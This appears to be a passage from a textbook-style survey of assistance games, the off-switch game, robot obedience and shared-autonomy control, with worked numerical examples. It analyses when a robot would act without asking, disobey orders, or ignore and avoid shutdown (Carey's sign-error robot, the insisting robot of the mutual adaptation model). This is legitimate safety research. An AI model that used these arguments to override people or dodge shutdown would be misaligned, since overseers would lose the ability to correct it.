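The arm could try to find out by watching her. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a record of someone's behaviour, assumes it was a good way to get what the person wanted, and works out which reward function would explain it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find two flaws in building a helper this way. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward function it infers from watching someone make her morning coffee will try to get coffee for itself. Giving the robot the fixed objective of getting the person what she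 wants easily fixes this. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL treats the person as if she were alone. If she knows that a robot is learning from her, she may do things that slow down her coffee-making but help the robot learn, such as showing it where she keeps the spare beans.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore define a game for two players, which later work calls an assistance game. It consists of:

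- a set of world states, such as which objects remain on the table
- a set of acts for the human and another for the robot
- a probability for each next state, given the present state and both acts
- a set of possible goals, of which the human has one, θ
- a reward that depends on the state, both acts and θ, and is the same for both players
- a prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and goal
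- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the current state, choose their acts and see what the other chose. The robot learns about θ from what the human does. Suppose the arm's prior probability that she has finished her wine is 0.7. She would slide the glass towards the arm with probability 0.8 if she had finished and 0.1 if she hadn't. If she slides it, the arm's probability rises to 0.56/0.59, or about 0.95.

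Planning for two agents with different information is normally very hard, because each has to consider everything that the other may have seen. An assistance game is simpler because the only private information is the human's goal, θ. The game can be treated as a problem for an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an act and gives the human a rule that assigns an act to every possible goal. The human then takes the act that the rule assigns to her actual goal. Since the coordinator doesn't know θ, it faces a POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for the goals, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at those probabilities.

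With five human acts and ten goals, the coordinator still has 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, rules to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that uses the human's full information to remove this exponential factor without losing optimality. The method also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

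The coordinator is imaginary, and nobody can program the person. If several pairs of policies are equally good, the person and the robot still have to settle on the same pair, as they did when three identical bottles made three plans equally good.

### Teaching the robot

The person and the robot share the same reward, so the person benefits whenever the robot learns something useful about her goal. She should therefore sometimes accept a worse result now to teach the robot.

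Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects her to ignore it concludes only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

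More generally, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. She should make one of each when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The same paper tests teaching in a simulation in which a robot learns from a demonstration which parts of a grid are valuable. An expert demonstrator goes straight to the best spot and stays there. A teaching demonstrator also visits the second-best area, so the robot learns about both. Across 500 randomly chosen goals, robots lost less reward after the teaching demonstrations. But both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether people teach like this.

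### One round of mutual reasoning

When a person teaches a robot, she chooses her acts partly for what they convey to it, and the robot should interpret them on that assumption. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) calls such a person pedagogic and such a robot pragmatic.

Their example is a structure of four blocks, two of which are already in place. The person adds the third block and the robot adds the fourth. She wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The team gains a point for each correct block and loses a point for each wrong one:

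| Person's block, then robot's | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

A literal robot assumes that she acts as she would alone. If she wants the wide shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, both places are equally good, so the robot expects her to pick the side half the time. Let b be the robot's initial probability that she wants the wide shape. When she puts her block at the side, this probability rises to b/(b + (1 − b)/2), which simplifies to 2b/(1 + b). The robot should put its own block at the side only if this new probability is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3.

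Now suppose b is 0.2. If she places her block at the side, the probability that she wants the wide shape rises only to 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she starts on top instead, the robot infers that she wants the tall shape and completes that. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term, because nothing she does will get her the wide shape. Assuming that she is more rational won't help, since the formula already assumes that she never makes a mistake.

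The paper's solution is to add one more round of reasoning. A pedagogic human predicts how the literal robot will respond, allowing for some randomness in its choices. At a moderate level of randomness (parameter set to 1) and b = 0.2, the literal robot follows a side block with another side block about 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block about 12% of the time. If the human wants the wide shape, starting at the side is worth 0.68 to her and starting on top −0.24. If she wants the tall shape, the side is worth 1.32 and the top 1.76. She therefore has a reason to start on top when she wants the tall shape, although she would be indifferent if she were alone. The pragmatic robot expects this, so it takes a side block to mean the wide shape and a top block to mean the tall one, and the team scores 2 whichever shape she wants.

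Lazarski and Fisac prove that one such round gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game if each goal has signalling acts that no other goal shares and signalling does not reduce the reward. The paperclip game fails the second condition, because the person gives up 0.02 in reward to send her signal. The proof also takes the limit in which both players are perfectly rational and assumes that the robot's list of goals includes the true one. In the accompanying tests, they computed the robot's beliefs in the block game over a range of priors and levels of rationality, without human participants.

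A pragmatic robot can do worse than a literal one if the person isn't teaching. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape and everyone acts as if alone. Half of those who want the tall shape will start at the side, and the pragmatic robot will build them the wrong shape. It averages 1.2 points, against 1.6 for the literal robot. If a fraction t of people teach, the pragmatic robot averages 1.2 + 0.8t, so it does better than the literal robot only if more than half of people teach.

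Lazarski and Fisac reply to such objections that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This is a good reply if people use the robot more than once. Someone who gets the wrong shape can start on top next time, but no opening move will get the wide shape from the literal robot.

### Proposing and waiting

A robot that is unsure what a person wants can also propose something and wait for her approval. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this to a single choice. The robot is considering an act worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. If it acts at once, bypassing its off switch, she gets U. If it switches itself off, she gets 0. If it proposes the act and waits, she can either let it go ahead and get U, or switch it off and get 0.

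In the wine glass example, success is again worth 3, failure −9, and leaving the glass to the person 0. The arm estimates a 70% chance of success, and the person can tell whether the attempt would succeed, perhaps because she can see how the gripper sits on the stem. Acting without asking is worth −0.6, as before, so if the arm doesn't ask, it should leave the glass to her. If it proposes the attempt and waits, she allows exactly the attempts that would succeed, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. In the original game, the robot is unsure of the person's preferences rather than its own grip, but the arithmetic is the same.

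Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative. The human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. The result holds even if the robot is confident. If the arm puts its chance of success at 90%, acting is worth 1.8 and waiting is worth 2.7.

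Waiting is useful only because her answer is related to U. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting at 70% would be worth −0.3, and the arm would do better to leave the glass alone. If a designer models her as part of the environment and assumes she steps in at fixed frequencies, the robot therefore has no reason to consult her.

If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 0.7 × 3(1 − e) − 0.3 × 9e = 2.1 − 4.8e to the 70% arm. This is better than doing nothing as long as e is below 0.4375, so she only has to be somewhat more accurate than a coin toss. For the 90% arm, waiting is worth 2.7 − 3.6e and acting is worth 1.8, so it goes ahead without her once e exceeds 0.25. A robot that is certain of U will wait only for someone who never errs. Robots are sometimes right not to defer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous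 car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper models this by letting the human allow the act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more error, the reverse of the convention for β in the first section. At β = 3, she stops a good attempt with the glass about 27% of the time but lets a bad one go ahead only about 5% of the time, and waiting is worth about 1.4. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

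Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ is the rate at which her probability of allowing the act rises with U, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the expected loss if her overrides were as random as lightning. The first is the gain from their not being random, which grows with the robot's uncertainty.

In the paper's simulations, robots with more uncertainty than their evidence justified produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions they could choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a balance between too little and too much uncertainty, since a robot that is too certain has little reason to let an irrational human stop it, while excessive uncertainty makes it defer so much that it is hardly useful.

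Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether the robot would value waiting. The usual argument that free information can't hurt requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. But we might prefer robots that give extra weight to the worst case, and exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable. These points matter if the robot makes its own decision after hearing the answer. They seem to matter less in the basic game, where a rational person's answer is binding. Waiting there is at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever U turns out to be, so even a very cautious robot has no reason to avoid it.

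Neth's second objection is that the robot may mishear the answer. This is more damaging than the first because it applies to the basic game too. In one of Neth's examples, a software assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, whose utility is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking outright has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Rob always understands the answer. If Rob confuses yes and no with probability e, the value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41e, so an error rate of just over 1.2% is enough to make Rob book without asking.

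### Obedience and its price

A robot that waits for approval still takes the initiative. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead considers a human who gives orders that the robot may or may not follow. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats each order as evidence about her preferences and then does what seems best for her. If the second robot has a correct model, it does at least as well on average. The two behave identically only if she is perfectly rational. Obedience therefore leads to worse results whenever people make mistakes, and in the long run the loss is greater for people who make more of them. In the simulations, the second robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

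Suppose the person has told the arm on fifty evenings to leave the can until last because it drips, and tonight she tells it to start with the can. If she said this absent-mindedly, the arm may well help her by ignoring it. But she may have a reason that the arm doesn't know about.

Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot's model left out some of the features the human cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. For example, if a robot arm's model includes only effort and the price of replacing things, it cannot account for an order to leave a cheap glass that belonged to the person's grandmother, so it treats the order as a mistake. Extra, irrelevant features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient at first, but it still learned to do as well as possible.

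Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features, using a robot that ignores the prior and acts on whichever goal makes the orders so far most likely. Such a robot obeys a first order whenever some goal in its model could justify it, and it acts the same even if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, ten orders in the simulations, and checks how many it would have obeyed if each had been the first. Unless it would have obeyed nearly all of them, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. The test helped the robots with missing features and did not harm the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

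### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people need an off switch most when the robot's software is faulty, but the theorems assume that it isn't. If a programmer drops a minus sign, for example, the arm might score a broken glass as +9 and calculate the value of acting as 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8. It would also expect a rational person to approve every attempt, so it would learn nothing from her answer and would treat a refusal as a mistake. If she makes mistakes with probability e, the arm values waiting at 4.8(1 − e). This is less than 4.8 whenever e is above zero, so the arm acts without asking, even though the true expected value of acting is −0.6.

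In one of Carey's games, a risky act is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, depending on her goal. A safe act is worth 1. In a tenth of cases, the robot has a sign error and scores the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky act whatever she orders, even if she orders it to shut down. She therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 per game. No game earns her more than 2, so she expects a loss whatever she does. If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders, she can order the safe act and shut the robot down if it disobeys. She then gets 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, an average of 0.9.

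Even a hard-coded off switch fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a robot that is working properly shuts itself down. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise have earned, the outcome depends on whether avoiding the switch slightly lowers or raises the robot's total reward.

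Carey also argues that the trial period of Milli and colleagues can miss some faults. Suppose the robot's model treats a good act and a bad act as the same act. During the trial, the human always chooses the good act and the robot predicts her choice perfectly, but once the trial ends, the robot performs the bad act.

The theorems are still correct, but Carey's examples show that they put the safeguard in the wrong place. Carey recommends a small module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else. The module should be simple enough to verify, and the learning system should have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a design could fit within an assistance game, but the paper doesn't supply one.

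The later paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far people's behaviour can depart from the standard models before a robot draws faulty conclusions about their goals. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also considers the size of the error. It counts a model as robust if a robot that relies on it always infers a goal within a set distance of the true one, even though people behave according to a different model. This guarantee covers errors in the model of human behaviour but not a sign error in the reward, which would need a separate safeguard.

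In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI either acts or asks at each step, and it learns from rewards when to ask. Its deference therefore doesn't depend on uncertainty about the human's goal, and it doesn't need a correct prior over goals. But it does depend on the rewards, and a programmer can get their sign wrong too. The off-switch game is the special case with one step, in which the human always checks and can only permit the action or shut the AI down.

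### What the person does not know

So far, the person has known everything relevant to her answer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files for a human. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

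| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected payoff is then 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and waits only with the new code, her policy stays the same and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even when the human is rational and shares the assistant's goal, it is sometimes best for the assistant to act without asking her.

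Garber and colleagues show that the robot can always defer if it observes nothing relevant beyond what the human observes, and need never defer if the reverse holds. When each observes something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot defer less. They can solve this if one tells the other everything it observes. If the arm can report all that its sensors register about the grip, it can safely leave the decision about the glass to the person. Limited communication doesn't guarantee this, and can even make the robot defer less.

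Their game attaches no penalty to asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds one penalty for asking and another for checking the proposal. Suppose these are 0.3 and 0.5 for the wine glass, and the person always checks correctly when the arm asks. At a 90% chance of success, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.9 for a total penalty of 0.8, so it is just worthwhile. At 95%, it prevents an expected loss of only 0.45, so the arm should go ahead without asking. The paper also identifies a less obvious problem with asking too often. A robot that asks only when something looks wrong warns the person by asking, but if it asks every time, the question carries no information and the person may shut down a good proposal.

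She may also not know what she wants. If she can't decide whether the saved effort is worth the risk to her grandmother's glass, her refusal doesn't show that U is negative. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats her response as a message to the robot, and extends the model to people with limited rationality or with several utility functions that can conflict. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of an assistance game, and requires that the robot never block a shutdown the human wants or cause one she doesn't. With either approach, the robot can't learn a preference she hasn't formed, so the arm may have to leave the glass where it is until she decides.

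### More than one person

The standard assistance game has one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing objectives only as a possible extension. Suppose two people share the table, and clearing the glass is worth 3 to one of them and −5 to the other, who hasn't finished drinking. The arm clears the glass if it asks the first person and leaves it if it asks the second, because each answer reveals the sign of U for only one person. The two values add up to −2, but the arm can't calculate that sum from a yes and a no, even if the two people's points are comparable. The arm could require both people to approve, but then it would leave a glass that one of them badly wants gone even if the other only slightly prefers it there.

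## Dividing control between human and robot

A person can decide whether a robot arm may act by answering yes or no. If she steers the arm with a joystick while its software corrects the path, she and the arm determine every movement together. Roboticists use the term shared autonomy for arrangements in which a human and a robot both influence the same stream of actions. One limiting case is teleoperation, in which the person chooses every movement and the robot only carries it out. The other is full autonomy, in which the robot chooses everything. Neither case involves a shared decision, because only one party chooses.

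Users of assistive arms have good reason to want something in between. A robot hand can move along three axes and rotate about three, but a joystick may control only two of these six motions at a time, so the user has to keep pressing a button to switch modes. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites interviews in which users of such arms said they generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort.

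### Blending two commands

The simplest way to share control is to take a weighted average of two commands:

u = (1 − a)u_H + a u_R

Here u_H is the velocity the person asks for, u_R is the velocity the robot would choose, and a is the robot's share of control. Setting a to 0 gives teleoperation, and setting it to 1 gives full autonomy. The arbitration function sets a, and it usually gives the robot more control as the robot becomes more confident about the person's goal. In one version, confidence is 1 − d/D when the robot's hand is a distance d from the nearest target, and zero beyond D. If D is 30 cm and a equals the confidence, the robot has a fifth of the control when its hand is 24 cm from the wine glass and four fifths when it is 6 cm away.

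Blending is easy to compute and often works well, but it can combine two safe commands into an unsafe one. Suppose the hand is moving towards the can, with the glass 20 cm ahead, and must pass at least 8 cm to one side of the glass to miss it. The person and the robot both command 10 cm per second forwards, but she adds 5 cm per second to the left and the robot adds 5 cm per second to the right. After two seconds, either command alone would take the hand past the glass, 10 cm to one side. The blended command takes it 10 − 20a cm to the left, so the hand hits the glass whenever a is between 0.1 and 0.9, and hits the middle of it when the shares are equal.

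Averaging the person's and the robot's commands is safe only if every command between two good ones is also good. That is often true of how fast to approach an object, but not of which side to pass it on. Javdani and colleagues point out that blending combines two independent decisions without evaluating the resulting action. A robot can avoid this by looking at the person's command first and then choosing a movement that fits it. For example, if the person steers left, the robot should help them pass on the left.

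### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending systems also tend to wait until they have identified a single goal before helping. When Javdani and colleagues had people spear bites of food with a robot arm, one such system helped only 31% of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start.

Their alternative, which Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) first described in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, is to plan over the probabilities of all the goals the person might have. The goal is the hidden part of a POMDP, and the robot looks for movements that help with several goals at once. An exact solution is intractable, so the robot approximates it by assuming that it will learn the goal at the very next step. The expected cost of a movement v is then a simple average:

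Q(b, u, v) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, u, v)

Here b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the position of the hand, u is the person's command, and Q_g is the total cost of finishing the task if g is the goal. The robot sees u, then picks the v with the lowest average cost.

For example, suppose the glass is 40 cm ahead of the hand and 10 cm to the left, the can is 40 cm ahead and 10 cm to the right, and the two goals are equally likely. The hand is 41.2 cm from each. If it moves 10 cm straight ahead, it is 31.6 cm from each. If it moves 10 cm directly towards the glass, the average distance is slightly larger, 32.0 cm. The best movement without guessing the goal is therefore straight ahead, whereas a robot that waits until it is confident of the goal leaves the person to cover all 41.2 cm. If the hand were directly between the two objects, no movement would bring it closer to both, and the robot would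 have to wait for the person to steer.

The robot assumes that it is about to learn the user's goal, so it never moves just to find out what that goal is. Javdani and colleagues accept this because a user with a joystick constantly supplies information. However, the robot must update its probabilities only from the user's commands. If it also counted the arm's motion as evidence, its own help would make it increasingly certain of the goal it already considered most likely.

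In the first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics used both methods to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and moved the joystick less with the probability-based method, but felt more in control with blending. They also tended to prefer blending, though the difference was not statistically significant. One participant admitted to being a little faster with the probability-based method but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

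The feeding experiment was harder. Twenty-three able-bodied participants used direct control, blending, the probability-based method and full autonomy to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The probability-based method led to significantly more successes than direct control or blending, and this time participants preferred it to blending. Its success rate was slightly higher than that of full autonomy, though the difference could be due to chance. Under full autonomy the robot picked the bite itself, so that condition doesn't show whether the robot could have given people the bite they wanted.

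### Insisting or complying

Javdani and colleagues assume that the person's goal is fixed and correct. But she may steer the arm towards an unstable grip on the glass, or towards a bottle too heavy for the arm. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that pushes for a goal it rates more highly, but gives way if the person won't change course.

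The model represents a person's adaptability, or willingness to change goals, as a number α. If she sees the robot arm pursuing a different goal from hers, she switches to its goal with probability α and keeps her own with probability 1 − α. The model assumes she considers only the last few steps, and in the experiment only the last one. The robot knows neither α nor her current goal, so it keeps probabilities over both. If she keeps steering left while the arm goes right, the robot gives more probability to low values of α.

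The robot also needs an incentive to give way. When two parties carry a table and pull in opposite directions, the table doesn't move, so disagreement itself stops progress. A joystick exerts no force on the robot's arm, however, and a robot rewarded only for reaching the better goal would ignore it. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore subtract points for every step on which the human and robot disagree. In their experiment, the better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of disagreement subtracted 0.32.

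Suppose, with these figures, that the bottles are six steps away and she always recognises which one the arm is heading for. If she never switches, the robot loses 6 × 0.32 = 1.92 points by insisting to the end and gains 1, so it should comply. If α is 0.75, she disagrees for 1.33 steps on average, so the robot loses only 0.43 points and should insist.

If both values of α are equally likely, the robot loses 1.17 on average by insisting to the end, which is more than it gains. It can instead insist for one step and see whether she switches. It loses 0.32 by doing this, but she switches with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so its net gain is 0.055 on average. If she doesn't switch, the probability that she is adaptable falls to 0.2, so another attempt isn't worthwhile and the robot should follow her.

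A robot can also get so close to its own choice that it no longer gives way. With three steps to go, it loses at most 0.96 by insisting, so it continues even if the person is certain never to switch. In simulations by Nikolaidis and colleagues, some stubborn users began by steering straight ahead, and by the time the robot had inferred that they were stubborn, it was close to the bottle it preferred and carried on.

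In the experiment, 51 people used a joystick and a robot arm to clear two bottles from a table. Each participant first said which bottle the arm should take, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better goal. Participants did the task three times with one of three robots. One robot always went for the better bottle, one always helped with the participant's choice, and one used the mutual adaptation model.

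With the mutually adaptive robot, 9 of 16 participants guided the arm to the better bottle in the final trial, and 12 of 16 did so at least once. With the robot that always helped, only 2 of 17 ever switched bottles. The robot that ignored its users necessarily scored highest, and the mutually adaptive one scored significantly higher than the one that always helped. Participants trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the one that ignored them, rating it 3.94 out of 5. They trusted it about as much as the one that always helped, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern of better performance and comparable trust in experiments on manipulation and social navigation.

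The "better" bottle was better only because the researchers had given it more points. The two bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the researchers had told participants that the robot had a mind of its own. So the experiment shows that many people will give up a mild preference when a robot pushes against it. They might have done the same if the robot had been wrong. The designer's scores define success here, rather than the person's goal as in an assistance game. The designer also sets the penalty for disagreeing with the person, and if it were zero, the robot would always overrule her.

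The model also leaves out learning about the task. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as a process in which both parties change their behaviour or their mental models. A person who follows the arm to another bottle has changed her behaviour, but she may not know why that bottle is better and may steer for the wrong one again next time.

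### Who moves first

A robot that insists on its choice is trying to lead in a leader-follower game, where the leader acts first and expects the follower to choose the best reply. Suppose the person and the arm must move past the wine glass on the same side. Passing on the left scores 3 for her and 2 for the robot, and passing on the right scores 2 for her and 3 for the robot. If they choose different sides, the glass breaks and each loses 9. If both choose at once, agreeing on either side is a Nash equilibrium. If she goes first, she steers left and the robot's best reply is also left, whereas they pass on the right if the robot goes first.

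Going first is an advantage here, whereas the person who could take the glass from the arm had the final say because she went last. Going last gives a person power only if refusing is a good option. She could take the glass without losing anything, but here, refusing to follow the arm round the glass would break it.

In Javdani and colleagues' system, the person moves first at every step, and the robot sees her command before responding. But they model her commands without accounting for the robot's response, so she isn't a leader in the full sense. The mutually adaptive robot does lead, but it expects the person to follow only with probability α.

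These models make different assumptions about how far ahead the person thinks, and real people probably differ in this too. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026), the robot estimates during the task how far ahead the person is thinking. It uses a level-k model, in which each level of player responds to a simpler one. A level-0 human acts as if the robot contributed nothing. A level-1 robot responds optimally to that human, a human at the next level responds to that robot, and so on.

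Suppose, for example, that the hand has to move one unit. The person contributes h and the robot contributes r, and both try to minimise (1 − h − r)² + h² + r², which penalises the remaining distance and the effort. A level-0 human ignores r and contributes 1/2. The robot's best response is 1/4, the human's best response to that is 3/8, and the robot's next response is 5/16. The values approach the Nash equilibrium, in which each contributes 1/3.

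Before the task starts, the robot computes a set of such policies. During the task, it compares how the arm moves with how it would have moved under each candidate human policy, and turns the differences into probabilities, giving less weight to older evidence. It then chooses the best response to the whole distribution. If it assigns a 60% probability to her contributing 0.5 and 40% to her contributing 0.375, her expected contribution is 0.45, so the robot should contribute 0.275.

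In simulations of a standard control problem and a two-dimensional robot arm, both with simulated humans, this approach gave the robot a lower running cost than responding only to the most likely human policy or averaging the robot's stored policies. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities cover only the candidate policies, so the robot can't identify a person who behaves in some other way.

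Their formula for the robot's response depends only on the person's expected input because they approximate future costs with a quadratic function. A quadratic function cannot represent an obstacle with a safe path on either side. If the robot thinks the person is equally likely to go left or right of the glass, her expected input is straight ahead, and the formula repeats the mistake that made blending fail.

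### Proposals, advice and authorization

In many systems, one party's command doesn't take effect until the other has considered it. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, divide such a decision into three stages, in which one party proposes an action, the other evaluates it, and the system resolves the proposal into the action it executes. How this happens depends on the interaction context, which pairs an authority level (how control is distributed) with an attention level (how much attention is available for evaluating the proposal).

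The central element is an interpretation function:

ℑ: (A_i × A_j) × (L × At) → Σ ∪ {⊥}

A_i and A_j are the moves available to the robot and the human, such as "advise", "request authorization", "authorize" or "do nothing". L is the set of authority levels and At the set of attention levels. For each pair of moves in each context, the function returns a member of Σ, the set of rules for resolving a proposal, or ⊥ if the combination is invalid, as when the human authorizes something nobody has proposed. Under two of the rules, teleoperation and full autonomy, the chosen action takes effect directly.

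Suppose the arm proposes to move the wine glass. If it is only advising, the person accepts with probability ρ and then steers the arm herself. If she rejects the advice, she does what she would have done anyway. If the arm is requesting authorization, she accepts with the same probability, but the arm then moves the glass on its own. If she refuses, control passes to her. If she is looking at her phone, the function might instead select a recovery rule, and the arm would hold still.

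Advice and authorization therefore differ in who carries out an accepted proposal. The arm moves the glass successfully 90% of the time on its own, which is worth 1.8 on the usual scores. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and, whenever she says no, she takes the glass by hand, which scores 0. Authorization is then worth 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44. If she succeeds 95% of the time when she steers, advice is worth 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92, so the arm should advise. If she succeeds only 80% of the time, advice is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the arm should ask for authorization.

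Shekhar and colleagues give an example with three bridges. The human is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.2, while the robot's is 0.99. She takes a safe bridge worth 16.6 to her if she steers alone, and the robot takes one worth about 120 if it steers alone. The third bridge is unpleasant to cross but worth about 132 in the long run if the human crosses it on the robot's advice. If she follows that advice with probability ρ and otherwise takes the safe bridge, advising her is worth 132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ). This is about 126 if she is attentive and ρ is 0.95, but only about 40 if she is distracted and ρ is 0.2. Advice is better than full autonomy if ρ is above roughly 0.9.

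The paper makes clear that these values mix two discount factors, but valuing the safe bridge at the robot's rate hardly changes the threshold. A bigger problem is that the third bridge is worth only 14.7 to her at her own discount factor, less than the safe one, so it is unclear why she would accept. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that people look further ahead when they pay attention. That may be true, but the paper tests the framework only in a simulated grid world. In that simulation, the robot's best advice beside the third bridge was to recommend it to an attentive human and steer a less attentive one away from it.

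Shekhar and colleagues prove that the framework reduces to an ordinary MDP, so it can't model any decision that an MDP couldn't. They describe the distinction as "not one of expressiveness but of representation". In an ordinary MDP, a designer could put the person's chance of saying yes directly into the transition probabilities for the glass, the can and every bottle. But if the person turned out to accept less often when tired, the designer would have to find and change all of those entries. With the interpretation function, the designer changes one acceptance rule. This saves no work if every combination of moves and context needs its own rule, and the paper doesn't measure the savings in practice. The framework also assumes that the robot can observe how attentive the person is.

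A person's attention can change during the task, and the robot's choices may affect it. In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (2026), Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib argue that the robot should plan for this by considering how a request now will affect the person's engagement later. If the arm asks permission for each of the three bottles, she may have stopped listening by the time it gets to the glass.

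### Who assigns the work

Control over movements is separate from control over who does which job. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) studied the second kind in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, with 24 participants who each worked with a mobile robot and a human assistant to build a Lego model. The team had to fetch and inspect each of eight kits of parts before building it, and the robot could only fetch.

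Each participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order. In the manual arrangement, the participant assigned all the tasks. In the semi-autonomous one, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the autonomous one, the robot assigned everything. The robot decided the order of the tasks in all three.

| Who assigns the tasks | Planning time | Assembly time |
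|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s |
| Participant and robot | 108 s | 564 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s |

Giving the robot full authority saved 347 seconds compared with the manual arrangement, but 285 of those seconds were saved in planning. Participants planned each arrangement only once, so they might have become faster with practice. The work itself went about 11% faster. When participants had some control over task assignment, they gave themselves more work than the robot would have given them, about 12% more if they chose only their own tasks. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

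Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign them themselves. The researchers had expected them to prefer having some control. However, one participant wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers", and some wanted the robot to assign the tasks but let them override it.

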